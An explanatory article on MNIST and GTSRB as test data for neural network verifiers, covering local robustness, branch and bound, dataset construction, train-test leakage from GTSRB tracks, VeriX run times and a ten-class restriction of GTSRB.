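# MNIST and GTSRB as test data for neural network verification

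## What a verifier proves and what the two datasets contain

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove or refute mathematically that a neural network has a stated property for every input in a set. The more familiar way to judge a network is to run it on test examples and count its errors. That gives exact knowledge of those examples and a statistical estimate for others like them, but it doesn't establish what the network does on any particular untested input. Programs that attempt such proofs are called verifiers. Since 2020, their developers have compared them in a yearly contest, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report eleven teams in the latest round in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

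Researchers often test verifiers on networks that classify small images, commonly from MNIST or the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB). MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, and GTSRB contains more than 50,000 colour photographs of road signs. Good networks label more than 99 per cent of either test set correctly, so both datasets are nearly too easy to be useful tests of recognition. They may still be useful for testing verifiers, because high accuracy does not make a network's properties easy to prove.

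### Local robustness

An image classifier turns a list of pixel values into a list of raw scores, one per class. These scores are the logits, and the class with the largest logit is the network's label for the image. Write x for the image, fⱼ(x) for the logit of class j, and k for the label that the network gives to x. The network is locally robust at x, for a perturbation size ε (epsilon), if

fₖ(x′) > fⱼ(x′) for every class j ≠ k and every image x′ with maxᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε.

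The formula means that the network keeps the original label when every pixel value moves up or down by at most ε, each independently of the rest. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ε of 1/255 lets each value move by one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The distance in the formula is the largest change to any single value, called the infinity norm. *VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) describes a system that uses a verifier to find which pixels a network's label depends on, and the paper's definition also allows distance to be measured as the sum of all the changes or as straight-line distance. Several of the competition's image benchmarks use the largest single change.

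The allowed images form a box with one dimension for each pixel value. The box contains infinitely many images, so testing them all is impossible. Testing only the corners is also infeasible, because an MNIST image has 784 pixels and its box therefore has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, a number with 237 digits. Even a network that classifies every corner correctly could still fail elsewhere in the box.

Local robustness is a weaker property than the word "robust" suggests. It covers only one image and its surroundings, and it doesn't depend on the true label, since k is whatever the network predicts. Wu and colleagues state that their system works on a prediction whether or not it is accurate. For example, a network that classifies an image of a 7 as a 1, and does the same for every image in the box around it, is locally robust at that image.

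### From a property to an answer

VNN-COMP packages each question as an instance, which consists of one network, one property and one time limit. Ladner and colleagues give the example of an MNIST classifier with one input image, one ε and one timeout. Somewhat confusingly, the property file describes a violation of the property, meaning an input inside the box for which another class scores highest. If a verifier shows that no such input exists, the property holds and the tool prints "unsat", for unsatisfiable. If it finds one, called a counterexample, the property is violated and the tool prints "sat".

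Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once. A claim that the property holds is harder to check, and usually nobody knows the right answer in advance. So when two tools disagree, the organisers accept a reported violation only if its counterexample works.

A run can also end without an answer, either because the verifier returns "unknown" or because it times out. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer of either kind and none for an unknown or a timeout, and it deducts 150 points for a wrong answer.

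A verifier is sound if it returns "verified" only when the property holds, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every question. A tool can be sound without being complete, and vice versa. SuperSimple, which Konstantin Kaulen entered in 2026 as a deliberately minimal baseline, first searches for a counterexample and then computes bounds on the network's outputs. It returns "unsat" if the bounds suffice for a proof and "unknown" otherwise, so its method is sound but incomplete. SobolBox, by Sarthak Das, samples inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs found, and then treats the resulting extremes as the true limits of the network's output. Even a thorough search can miss a violation, so an "unsat" from SobolBox is not a proof. Das describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound".

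Completeness assumes unlimited time, so a complete verifier will still time out on hard instances under a limit of a few minutes. To a reader of the results, a timeout is no more informative than an "unknown".

### A network small enough to check by hand

A network with two inputs can show how a sound method may fail to prove something true. The network computes h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where ReLU, a very common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Its two outputs are y₁ = 2h and y₂ = h. At x₁ = x₂ = 0.5, h is 1, so y₁ = 2 is greater than y₂ = 1 and the label is class 1. With ε = 0.3, each input can take any value from 0.2 to 0.8, and the verifier must prove that y₁ stays above y₂ for all such inputs.

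Interval arithmetic, one of the simplest sound methods, computes the range of each value in the network, one step at a time. The sum of the inputs lies between 0.4 and 1.6. It is never negative, so h has the same range. Doubling h gives y₁ a range of 0.8 to 3.2, while y₂ keeps the range 0.4 to 1.6. These ranges overlap and don't rule out y₁ being 0.8 while y₂ is 1.6, so the method returns "unknown". But that combination is impossible, because y₁ is 0.8 only when h is 0.4, and then y₂ is also 0.4. The property holds because y₁ − y₂ equals h, which is at least 0.4. The method can't prove this because, although each range is correct, the ranges don't record that y₁ and y₂ depend on the same h.

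One repair is to split the input box. The verifier can halve the range of each input, which gives four smaller boxes, and run the same interval arithmetic on each. Where both inputs lie between 0.5 and 0.8, y₁ is at least 2.0 and y₂ at most 1.6, which is a proof for that box. In the two boxes where one input is in the upper half of its range and the other in the lower, y₁ is at least 1.4 and y₂ at most 1.3, so these are proved too. The box with both inputs between 0.2 and 0.5 remains unproved, because the bounds allow y₁ to be as low as 0.8 and y₂ as high as 1.0. Splitting this box into four in the same way gives a proof for each part. In the part with the smallest margin, both inputs lie between 0.2 and 0.35, y₁ is at least 0.8 and y₂ at most 0.7. The seven proofs together cover the whole original box.

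A method that keeps h as a symbol would have needed no cutting here, because it can simplify 2h − h to h. Many verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, which took first place in 2026, work roughly this way, using linear formulas instead of plain ranges. But this approach has difficulty when the input of a ReLU can be either positive or negative, which never happens in the network above.

Now suppose the network is slightly different. Let s = x₁ + x₂ − 1, which runs from −0.6 to 0.6 over the same box, let h = ReLU(s), and let the outputs be y₁ = h + 0.1 and y₂ = s/2. Since h equals s in one half of the box and 0 in the other, no single linear formula gives h over the whole box. Interval arithmetic guarantees only that y₁ − y₂ is at least 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, so the result is again unknown. Treating the two halves separately gives a proof for each, and together they cover the box. If s is zero or more,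 then h = s and the difference is s/2 + 0.1, which is at least 0.1. If s is negative, then h = 0 and the difference is 0.1 − s/2, which is more than 0.1.

A well-chosen linear bound would verify even this network without a split, since h ≥ s/2 for every s. In a network with thousands of ReLUs, however, each such bound leaves a little slack, which accumulates from layer to layer until the final bound is too loose to prove anything. Exact verifiers therefore split the problem into cases. They compute bounds, split wherever the bounds fail, compute bounds again on the pieces, and stop when every piece has a proof or some piece has produced a counterexample. This loop is called branch and bound. Splitting the input range suits networks with few inputs. PyRAT, a tool from the French institute CEA-List, can do this on smaller problems and splits on the ReLUs of larger networks, where each split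 fixes one ReLU as active or inactive. The number of cases can double with every ReLU, which is the main reason exact verification takes so much computation.

Increasing ε to 0.5 also produces a counterexample for the first network. The box then includes the input (0, 0), where both outputs are 0, so y₁ does not exceed y₂.

A "verified" answer is a certificate for one network, one image and one set of perturbations, and a published test usually summarises many certificates in a single number. Verified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that the verifier proves locally robust. A 7 that the network classifies as a 1 therefore does not count, even if the label stays the same under every perturbation. Suppose a network classifies 980 of 1,000 images correctly, and the verifier proves 900 of these robust, finds counterexamples for 30 and runs out of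 time on 50. Verified accuracy is 90 per cent, and the true share of images that are both correct and robust is between 90 and 95 per cent. A faster verifier could raise the reported figure with no change to the network.

### MNIST

In the late 1980s the US Census Bureau wanted machines to read handwritten forms, and it enlisted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to evaluate the available systems. NIST's digits came from about 2,100 census field workers and from 500 high school students in Bethesda, Maryland, who filled in forms during class. A competition in 1992 used the field workers' digits for training and the students' digits for testing. Systems that misread less than 1 per cent of the field workers' digits misread roughly 10 per cent of the students'. This is a clear example of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train a network and the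 data it is later used on. The students crossed their sevens far more often, and people at the time suspected that they had also taken less care. In addition, the software that cut the field workers' digits out of the forms was an older design that failed more often, and it had probably discarded many of the hard ones.

MNIST (the M stands for "modified") dates from 1994 or slightly earlier. Its makers removed the shift by mixing digits from students and field workers. They split the students into two groups of 250, put one group's digits in the training set and the other's in the test set, and added field workers' digits until each set held 60,000. They kept only 10,000 of the test images. About half the digits in each set therefore come from students and half from field workers, and no student contributed to both sets.

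The original digit images were pure black and white, 128 pixels on a side. MNIST's makers shrank each digit to fit a 20 × 20 pixel square, which introduced grey levels, and placed it in a 28 × 28 frame with its centre of mass in the middle. An MNIST image is therefore a list of 784 numbers, and the digit is always centred and about the same size. The dataset has ten classes.

Ordinary networks classify MNIST digits accurately. The weakest entry on the dataset's original list of results, a linear classifier on unprocessed images, gets 12 per cent wrong. A plain network with 800 hidden units gets 1.6 per cent wrong, and the best single convolutional networks (networks that slide small filters across the image) get about 0.25 per cent wrong, or 25 images out of 10,000. One group of three networks voting together has reached 0.09 per cent, or nine images. The dataset has at least four known wrong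 labels, so there is little room for improvement.

Differences in accuracy between networks at this level can be due to chance. *Proper evaluation protocols*, a handout by Fleuret for a deep learning course, reports the results of running one MNIST experiment 100 times, changing only the random starting weights. The error ranged from 0.82 to 1.3 per cent, with a median of 1.0. If a network trained with a new method is a third of a point less accurate, a single run cannot show that the method caused the drop.

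### GTSRB

*The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2011) introduced the GTSRB traffic sign images for a competition at a neural network conference. *Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012) followed with the complete dataset and the final results. The images come from about ten hours of video, which the team recorded in daylight from a moving car on various types of German road in March, October and November 2010. The camera took 25 frames a second at 1360 × 1024 pixels, and the team marked and labelled the signs with annotation software.

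A car approaching a sign films it repeatedly, and Stallkamp and colleagues call the resulting series of images a track. Each physical sign in GTSRB has exactly one track. The researchers started with 144,769 labelled images of 2,416 signs in 70 classes. They dropped every track with fewer than 30 images and every class with fewer than nine tracks, and took 30 images at equal intervals from each longer track that remained. This sampling corrects for the car's speed. A slow approach can produce about 250 nearly identical images and a fast one about five, so signs usually passed at low speed, such as stop signs and low speed limits, would otherwise have been heavily overrepresented.

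The final dataset had 51,840 images in 43 of the original 70 classes. At 30 images per track, that is 1,728 physical signs, consistent with the paper's "more than 1,700". GTSRB has therefore always been limited to the types of sign that one team met often enough on its drives, and some of the 43 classes are still much more frequent than others.

Unlike the digits, the signs vary in size. They range from 15 × 15 to 222 × 193 pixels, with a margin of about a tenth around the sign. The download page, Institut für Neuroinformatik's *Dataset*, gives 250 × 250 as the largest image size and notes that the images are not necessarily square, nor the signs centred. Almost all networks need inputs of one fixed size, so users of GTSRB have to rescale the images first. The competition's winners cropped each image to the sign and scaled it to 48 × 48, while Pierre Sermanet and Yann LeCun used 32 × 32.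 Stallkamp and colleagues point out that scaling removes detail from large images, adds artefacts to small ones and distorts those with the wrong proportions. Scaling also affects what is verified, because the box of allowed changes surrounds the rescaled image, where one pixel may stand for dozens of pixels in the photograph.

The competition ran in two stages, and the official split follows those stages. Half of the images were the first training set, a quarter were the test set for the online stage, and the last quarter stayed secret until the final. The first two parts now form the training set, and the last part, with 12,630 images, is the test set. Each part has the same class proportions.

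The team also tested people. In the 2012 experiment 32 volunteers labelled about 400 test images each, with an enlarged and a contrast-enhanced copy beside the original, and got 98.84 per cent right on average. The team then tried out eight people on 500 other images, picked the best, and had that one person label the entire test set, over several sessions. The result was 99.22 per cent. The winning entry, a committee of convolutional networks from the Swiss institute IDSIA, reached 99.46 per cent. Sermanet and LeCun's network scored 98.31 per cent, below the average volunteer, and the best of the simple linear classifiers managed 95.68. On the public leaderboard of the Institut für Neuroinformatik a later network stands at 99.71 per cent. (The results table in the 2011 paper prints the human score of the first stage as 99.81 per cent. It is apparently a misprint for 98.81, since the row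 stands between 98.97 and 97.88.)

The committee beat the best person by 0.24 points, which became a well-known case of machines beating people. The gap is about 30 images, the length of one track. Stallkamp and colleagues report a p-value of about 0.014 from McNemar's test, which assumes that the images are independent. Thirty views of the same sign are not, so the evidence is probably weaker than the p-value suggests. They found, for example, that more than 15 per cent of the committee's mistakes came from one overexposed right-of-way sign, whose yellow centre had mostly disappeared in half of the images of its track. The person had no trouble with that sign and mainly misread the digits on low-resolution speed limit signs.

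### Why a random split fails on tracks

Because of this dependence between images, splitting GTSRB at random fails almost completely, although it is the standard advice for most image collections. Images from the same track end up in different sets. The problem arises when someone wants a validation set, or has removed some classes and wants new training and test sets.

If a random split sends three quarters of the images to training, about 22 of the 29 other images in a test image's track end up in the training set on average. The chance that none do is about one in 10¹⁷. For a test image that is neither first nor last in its track, the chance that at least one of the images just before and after it goes into training is about 94 per cent. Images in a track show the same sign, with the same stickers and dents, against much the same background, although the sign grows and the light and angle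 change as the car approaches. A network tested this way can score well by recognising individual signs it saw in training, so its score is a poor guide to how well it would recognise signs on other roads.

Stallkamp and colleagues assigned whole tracks to one set or another, because otherwise the sets "could not be considered stochastically independent". They also questioned an earlier study on this point, which had used some 36,000 images of Spanish signs and reported 95.5 per cent accuracy. Its random split preserved only the proportions of the classes, so it was unclear whether training and test images showed the same signs.

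Other driving datasets still have this problem. *Evaluating Train-Test Data Leakage in Automotive Image Datasets* (2026) compares the default training and test sets of six widely used datasets. It reports 4,513 pairs of almost identical images in KITTI, affecting 25 per cent of its test images. In ZOD, the share is 5 per cent. GTSRB is not among the six, and its official split is designed to rule out this kind of leakage, but leakage can still occur when users make their own splits.

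It is easy to avoid on the training set. According to course notes at BYU-Idaho, each training file's name begins with its track number and ends with the image's position in the track, so a few lines of code can keep the tracks of each class whole. The test files have only a running number, assigned in random order. Stallkamp and colleagues shuffled them to stop competitors from guessing a label from neighbouring images, so nobody can regroup the test images by sign from the file names. Anyone who pools the official training and test sets and splits them again therefore has no simple way to keep tracks together.

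If a sound verifier proves that a network is locally robust at an image, the proof holds even if there is leakage between the training and test sets. But a network is likely to separate the classes by a wider margin near images it has trained on, and robustness is easier to prove where the margin is wider, so leakage probably inflates verified accuracy as well as ordinary accuracy. The 12,630 images in the official GTSRB test set show only about 421 physical signs, so 100 test images drawn from a handful of tracks are much weaker evidence than 100 images of 100 different signs.

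### The two datasets as input to a verifier

The properties of a dataset that matter to a verifier are the number of input values that may vary and the number of classes it must rule out. MNIST fixes both. With GTSRB, the number of input values depends on the scale and colour the experimenter chooses. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values. Sermanet and LeCun discarded colour in the final stage, which leaves 1,024. The GTSRB networks in VNN-COMP 2026 take images of 30, 48 or 64 pixels on a side, or 2,700 to 12,288 values in colour. Red, green and blue values vary separately, so the box around a colour image contains changes of hue as well as brightness. A proof of local robustness must show that the original label scores higher than 42 other classes on GTSRB, compared with nine on MNIST. A single class that the verifier cannot rule out leaves the instance unsettled.

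| | MNIST | GTSRB at 32 × 32 in colour |
|---|---|---|
| Input values that may vary | 784 (28 × 28, one grey value each) | 3,072 (32 × 32, three colour values each) |
| Classes | 10 | 43 |
| Rival classes to rule out for each image | 9 | 42 |
| Images before any rescaling | all 28 × 28 | up to 250 × 250, often not square |
| Official test set | 10,000 digits | 12,630 images of about 421 signs |
| Images to keep on one side of a split | digits by the same writer | images from the same track |

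## Why verification is tested on small images

Computing time limits the choice of dataset for testing a verifier more than anything else. Running a network on one image takes a fraction of a second, but an exact proof about every image in a box can take hours or never finish. Proofs get harder to finish as images and networks grow.

### The cost of an exact answer

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that a proposed counterexample is easy to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

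The proof turns 3-SAT, a well-known logic problem, into a network. The problem consists of true-or-false variables and a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to find out whether some choice of values makes every clause true. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not c" becomes 1 − c, and the whole clause can be written as 1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + 1 − c)), which is 1 if at least one part is true and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the clause values. With 50 clauses, the sum can reach 50 only if some choice of values satisfies them all, so a verifier that determines whether the output can reach 50 also solves the logic problem.

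The inputs in a box can also lie between 0 and 1, which the puzzle does not allow. Two more ReLUs per variable rule this out: ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) equals ½ only when x is 0 or 1, and the property can demand that value. (Katz and colleagues use a similar pair of ReLUs with a small constant in place of ½. The condition they print also admits values in the middle of the range, but demanding that the sum equal the constant repairs it.)

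NP-completeness describes the worst case, and networks trained on digits are not built to encode logic puzzles, but the source of the difficulty is the same. Once every ReLU is fixed as active (positive input) or inactive (negative input), the network is a linear function, and standard methods handle linear problems efficiently. But each split on a ReLU's state turns one problem into two, as *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) explains, so n ReLUs can produce 2ⁿ cases, which is about a million for 20 ReLUs and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300.

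Verifiers rarely have to check every combination of ReLU states. If the bounds show that a ReLU's input keeps the same sign throughout the box, the ReLU's state is known and the verifier doesn't need to split it. Only an undecided ReLU, whose input can take either sign, can double the number of cases. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, therefore describe the cost as exponential in the number of undecided units, not in the size of the network.

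### What makes a unit undecided

Suppose a unit in the first layer computes z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b before its ReLU, and let z₀ be the value of z at the original image. If each input can change by up to ε, then z can change by up to ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) in either direction. The unit is undecided when this amount is greater than |z₀|.

The sum has one term for each input value, so larger images lead to more undecided units. In a fully connected network, each first-layer unit receives every input value. If the weights have an average size of 0.05 and ε is 0.01, z can move by about 0.39 either way with the 784 inputs of an MNIST image, and by about 1.54 with the 3,072 inputs of a 32 × 32 colour image. Both figures grow in proportion to ε. The real increase from larger images is usually smaller, because networks with more inputs tend to have smaller weights.

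In a convolutional network, each unit receives only a small patch of the image, so a larger image adds units to the first layer without widening the range of each one. A 3 × 3 filter fits at 676 positions in a 28 × 28 MNIST image and at 900 in a GTSRB image scaled to 32 × 32. Each position has its own ReLU, so a layer of 32 such filters has 21,632 ReLUs on MNIST and 28,800 on GTSRB.

Wider layers also contain more units that may be undecided, and depth adds to the difficulty because the slack in the bounds grows from layer to layer. The networks in published tests are therefore small. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) uses two MNIST networks with 512 and 1,024 ReLUs. Its other three networks have between 3,172 and 6,756 ReLUs and classify CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object.

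### Run times on the two datasets

VeriX, the system that finds which pixels a network's label depends on, gives a direct comparison of the two datasets, because Wu and colleagues ran it on both with the same network designs and the same ε. It works through the image one pixel at a time:

1. At the start, every pixel is fixed at its original value.
2. VeriX frees the next pixel, so that this pixel and all those it has already freed can each change by up to ε, while the rest stay fixed.
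3. The verifier checks whether any such change can alter the label.
4. If the verifier proves that the label cannot change, the pixel stays free. If it finds a counterexample, VeriX fixes the pixel again, adds it to the explanation and keeps the counterexample.
5. The loop ends when VeriX has tried every pixel.

As long as the pixels in the explanation keep their values, no change of up to ε in the others can alter the label. The size of the explanation depends on the order in which VeriX checks the pixels. It measures how much deleting or inverting each pixel changes the network's confidence, and then starts with the pixels that change it least. In one MNIST comparison, explanations averaged 181 pixels with this order and 294 with a random order.

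One explanation requires hundreds of checks, so small differences in the cost of a check add up. Wu and colleagues report these average times with a complete verifier and an ε of 3 per cent of the pixel range:

| Network | ReLUs | MNIST, one check | MNIST, one image | GTSRB, one check | GTSRB, one image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small dense | 20 | 0.013 s | 161 s | 0.091 s | 675 s |
| Larger dense | 60 | 0.055 s | 616 s | 0.257 s | 1,830 s |
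| Small convolutional | 20 | 0.484 s | 4,957 s | 1.574 s | 12,935 s |

Explaining a GTSRB image takes between 2.6 and 4.2 times as long as explaining an MNIST image, even though Wu and colleagues kept only ten classes of sign. With the convolutional network, one explanation takes about 83 minutes on MNIST and 3.6 hours on GTSRB. At that rate, explaining 100 signs would take 15 days.

An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so one check per pixel at 0.013 seconds each would take about 10 seconds, but verifying an image took 161 seconds. Part of the gap probably arises because the verifier has to rule out each of the nine rival labels separately. A dense network that estimates an aircraft's position took less time per image than the MNIST network, although its checks were slower, and Wu and colleagues explain this by its lack of rival labels.

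The number of undecided ReLUs determines how many cases there can be. The small dense and small convolutional networks both have 20 ReLUs, so neither can produce more than about a million cases. Yet the convolutional network took 31 times as long per MNIST image. Its convolution layers have no ReLUs, but they add many intermediate values that the verifier must handle in every case, which probably explains the extra time.

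Incomplete verification can take less time. Wu and colleagues replaced VeriX's complete verifier with DeepPoly, a sound method that computes linear bounds and never splits a problem into cases. When DeepPoly returns "unknown" for a pixel, VeriX adds that pixel to the explanation, so the explanation remains valid but may contain pixels it doesn't need. On MNIST the average explanation grew from 181 to 331 pixels, while the time fell from 175 to 106 seconds. On GTSRB the average grew only from 357 to 385 pixels, and the time stayed at about 855 seconds.

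In this comparison, ε was 5 per cent for MNIST and 0.5 per cent for GTSRB. Wu and colleagues attribute the contrast in results to this tenfold difference, because bounds alone are often enough for a proof when the box is small. The contrast therefore does not show that incomplete methods suit traffic signs better.

With DeepPoly, VeriX could also handle much larger networks. It took 1,841 seconds to explain each MNIST image for a network with 50,960 ReLUs. This was less than half the time complete checking took with the 20-ReLU convolutional network, although the tests ran on different computers. For a GTSRB network with 106,416 ReLUs, it took 8,770 seconds per image.

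*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) describes a method that tries many pixels at once and reuses the case splits from earlier checks. On small dense networks, it was up to 16 times as fast as earlier methods. But on an MNIST network with about 230,000 ReLUs, a standard explanation still took about four hours, with an ε of 0.25 and a limit of 60 seconds per check. These explanations contained 452 pixels on average, and each pixel was included because the verifier ran out of time without finding a counterexample.

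As a remedy, De Palma and colleagues propose a different definition of an explanation. When a check times out, their algorithm marks the pixel as unknown but leaves it free in later checks, which makes counterexamples easier to find. This cut the time to about 74 minutes, and the verifier found counterexamples for 207 pixels on average.

### What each dataset is good for

Verifying networks on small images takes less computation, so researchers can test more networks. *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) compared eight complete verifiers on 41 MNIST networks and 38 CIFAR-10 networks, using 100 images per network and allowing an hour for each attempt. Even with images this small, the study used about 16 years of processor time and one year of graphics-card time. A similar study on large photographs would be hard to fund.

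Verifiers can also prove robustness for many MNIST instances. König used an ε of 0.012 for both MNIST and CIFAR-10 in the main analysis. On the ReLU networks, CPU verifiers settled 1,913 of 2,500 MNIST instances, 1,744 of them with proofs. On CIFAR-10 they settled 972 of 2,500, only 26 with proofs. GPU verifiers settled more than 90 per cent of the instances on each dataset, but only 102 of their 2,364 answers on CIFAR-10 were proofs. König counted disputed instances as proofs, so the proof counts may be slightly too high. If nearly every answer is a counterexample, a test mostly measures how well a tool searches for violations, which ordinary attack programs can also do. A smaller ε would produce more proofs. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) uses 0.01 for MNIST and GTSRB but 0.001 for CIFAR-10, because its CIFAR-10 network was "not very robust".

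Many groups have tested the same MNIST networks, so a new result is easy to compare with old ones. The digits also make it easy to see whether a property is reasonable. For example, a clear 7 still looks like a 7 if every pixel changes by at most a tenth of the range from black to white. People can check explanations by eye too. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the explanation for a handwritten 2 includes black background pixels on the left and in the middle, because white pixels there might turn the digit into a 0 or a 3.

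GTSRB is useful because it is less simple in some ways. The images are photographs with glare, shadow and cluttered backgrounds, and a verifier must also handle colour, more input values and, with the full dataset, more rival classes. Mistakes have obvious consequences on a road, and a proof can help with practical questions, such as whether the background affects the label. On the signs that Wu and colleagues show, the explanations mostly cover the contents of the sign, such as the arrow on a "keep right" sign, so the network's label does not depend on small changes in the surroundings. But visual inspection is less reliable here. Even the best person in the 2012 experiment misread speed limits at low resolution, so the right label for a slightly altered sign isn't always clear.

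### From the first verifiers to current practice

In 2017, Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to verify 45 prototype networks for a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, not image classifiers. Each network had 300 ReLUs but only five inputs, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft. This was a large advance, since earlier tools designed for neural networks could handle only a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. A survey from the end of that year, *Adversarial Examples* (2017), still put the limit of Reluplex at several hundred units.

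Huang and colleagues (2017), Ehlers (2017), Gehr and colleagues (2018), and Tjeng and colleagues (2019) were among the first to verify networks for MNIST or GTSRB. Gehr and colleagues computed bounds that cover every possible output, while the others searched through cases. Tjeng and colleagues wrote the network as linear equations and inequalities, with yes-or-no variables for the states of the ReLUs, so that an off-the-shelf solver could process it. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen still build on that encoding.

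Benchmarks made for one verifier were soon used with others. *DNNV* (2021) presents a program that translates networks and properties into the formats of different verifiers. The program made benchmark sets available to more verifiers, including a set of 600 local robustness properties of six MNIST networks.

König reviewed how researchers benchmark verifiers and concluded that a local robustness benchmark is "most often" a classifier for MNIST or CIFAR-10, but gave no count to support this. In VNN-COMP 2022, CIFAR networks outnumbered MNIST networks 13 to 2, so MNIST may be more common in individual papers than in the competition.

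Recent papers also test on small images. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen use MNIST and CIFAR-10 to test a method that verifies similar images in groups, which cut total analysis time from 13 hours to 5 on average. GTSRB appears more often in work that uses a verifier to explain a network's behaviour, as VeriX does. De Palma and colleagues use GTSRB, as does *Explaining, Fast and Slow*. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which looks for the parts of a network responsible for a given behaviour, lists MNIST, GTSRB and CIFAR-10 among four "standard benchmarks" and uses all 43 of GTSRB's sign classes.

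### The objection that convenience decides

A sceptic could reply that a dataset becomes standard because the tools can handle it, and that nobody needs a proof about handwritten digits. There is good evidence for this view. König notes that researchers usually evaluate a verifier on a few benchmarks, which they have often created for that purpose. The networks may also be weaker than anyone would use in practice. Wu and colleagues' main MNIST network has only 20 ReLUs in its hidden layers and classifies 92.26 per cent of digits correctly, while a plain network with 800 hidden units exceeds 98 per cent. They chose it to see whether a very simple network would give sensible explanations.

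Image benchmarks that test local robustness around a single image also leave out many kinds of property. In *NN4SysBench* (2024), Lin, He and colleagues built benchmarks from networks that do jobs inside computer systems, such as finding records in a database or controlling internet traffic. Some of the properties they want to prove compare two inputs. For instance, a video service should not lower the picture quality when network conditions improve. Other properties hold only with a certain probability or concern what eventually happens over time.

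The best argument for small images is that harder data would often make the test less informative. Once most instances time out, the results mostly reflect the time limit, as happened with the 452 pixels in the experiment by De Palma and colleagues. To compare verifiers, a researcher needs instances that some tools can solve and others cannot, and small images supply plenty of them. Whether anyone needs the proofs matters little for this purpose. König adds that most verification tasks can be translated into local robustness queries, so progress on images should help elsewhere. That is plausible for properties that limit the output over a box of inputs, but much less so for the probabilistic and time-dependent properties that Lin and colleagues describe.

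The case for small images does not justify relying on a single dataset. In König's study, the verifier nnenum settled 1,754 of the 2,500 MNIST instances for ReLU networks but only 76 of the 2,500 for CIFAR-10. Neurify, another verifier, settled 871 on MNIST and 915 on CIFAR-10. The ranking of the two tools therefore reverses between datasets, partly because Neurify could not read the file format of many of the MNIST networks. A researcher who starts with MNIST, where proofs take little compute, should repeat the comparison on GTSRB or CIFAR-10 before ranking the tools.

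## Restricting GTSRB to its most frequent classes

For VeriX, Wu and colleagues kept ten of GTSRB's 43 classes, those "with highest occurrence in the training set". They explain in an appendix that GTSRB is "not as identically distributed as MNIST" and that they wanted "to avoid potential distribution shift". Their small convolutional network, with 20 ReLUs, classified 93.83 per cent of the test images correctly.

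There are good reasons to restrict GTSRB to its most frequent classes, but the stated one, reducing the shift between training and test data, is weak. Dropping classes can remove differences in class proportions, and the official training and test sets have almost none.

### Making the cut

The procedure takes six steps:

1. Count the training images in each class. The download page of the Institut für Neuroinformatik describes a training archive with one folder per class, each with its own annotation file, so a short script can do this.
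2. Rank the classes by their counts.
3. Keep the top ten and delete the training images of the other 33.
4. Renumber the kept classes from 0 to 9 to match the network's ten outputs.
5. Delete the test images of the same 33 classes and renumber the rest in the same way.
6. Train a new network with ten outputs and measure its accuracy on the remaining test images.

The list in step 5 has to come from the training set so that the test labels don't influence the design of the experiment. Step 6 requires a new network because deleting 33 outputs from a trained 43-class network would leave hidden layers trained to separate all 43 signs.

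Wu and colleagues give the rule without listing the classes, but the counts in the official files determine the list:

| Sign | Official class number | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit 50 | 2 | 2,250 | 750 |
| Speed limit 30 | 1 | 2,220 | 720 |
| Yield | 13 | 2,160 | 720 |
| Priority road | 12 | 2,100 | 690 |
| Keep right | 38 | 2,070 | 690 |
| No passing for vehicles over 3.5 tonnes | 10 | 2,010 | 660 |
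| Speed limit 70 | 4 | 1,980 | 660 |
| Speed limit 80 | 5 | 1,860 | 630 |
| Road work | 25 | 1,500 | 480 |
| No passing | 9 | 1,470 | 480 |
| All ten | | 19,620 | 6,480 |

The table includes all five signs that Wu and colleagues name in their examples (keep right, a speed limit of 50, road work, no passing and yield). The counts for all 43 classes add up to 39,209 training and 12,630 test images, the same totals as in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022). The ten classes therefore cover 50.0 per cent of the training images and 51.3 per cent of the test images. At 30 images per track, the test images in these ten classes show 216 physical signs.

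The eleventh class, the speed limit of 100, has 1,440 training images, only one track fewer than the tenth, "no passing". With two more tracks in the training set, it would have replaced "no passing", and the ten-class set would have contained five speed limits instead of four. The test set has the same ten most frequent classes, also by a margin of one track.

### What dropping classes can and cannot change

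Write p(y) for the proportion of images that belong to class y, and p(x | y) for the distribution of images within that class, meaning how its signs look in the photographs. The probability of drawing image x with label y is then

p(x, y) = p(y) · p(x | y).

Training and test data can differ in p(y) or p(x | y). A difference in p(y) alone is a label shift, as when the test set has twice the share of stop signs but was photographed under the same conditions as the training set. If p(x | y) differs, signs of the same class look different, perhaps because the test photographs come from another camera, a darker season or another country.

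If a researcher keeps only the classes in a set K, the proportion of each kept class becomes p(y)/p(K), where p(K) is the share of all images that belong to those classes. Within each kept class, the distribution of images p(x | y) does not change. If the yield signs in the test set were more faded than those in the training set, that difference remains after the cut.

The restriction also keeps the overexposed sign that the winning committee misclassified in the original competition. Its yellow centre means it must be a priority road sign, the fourth most frequent class.

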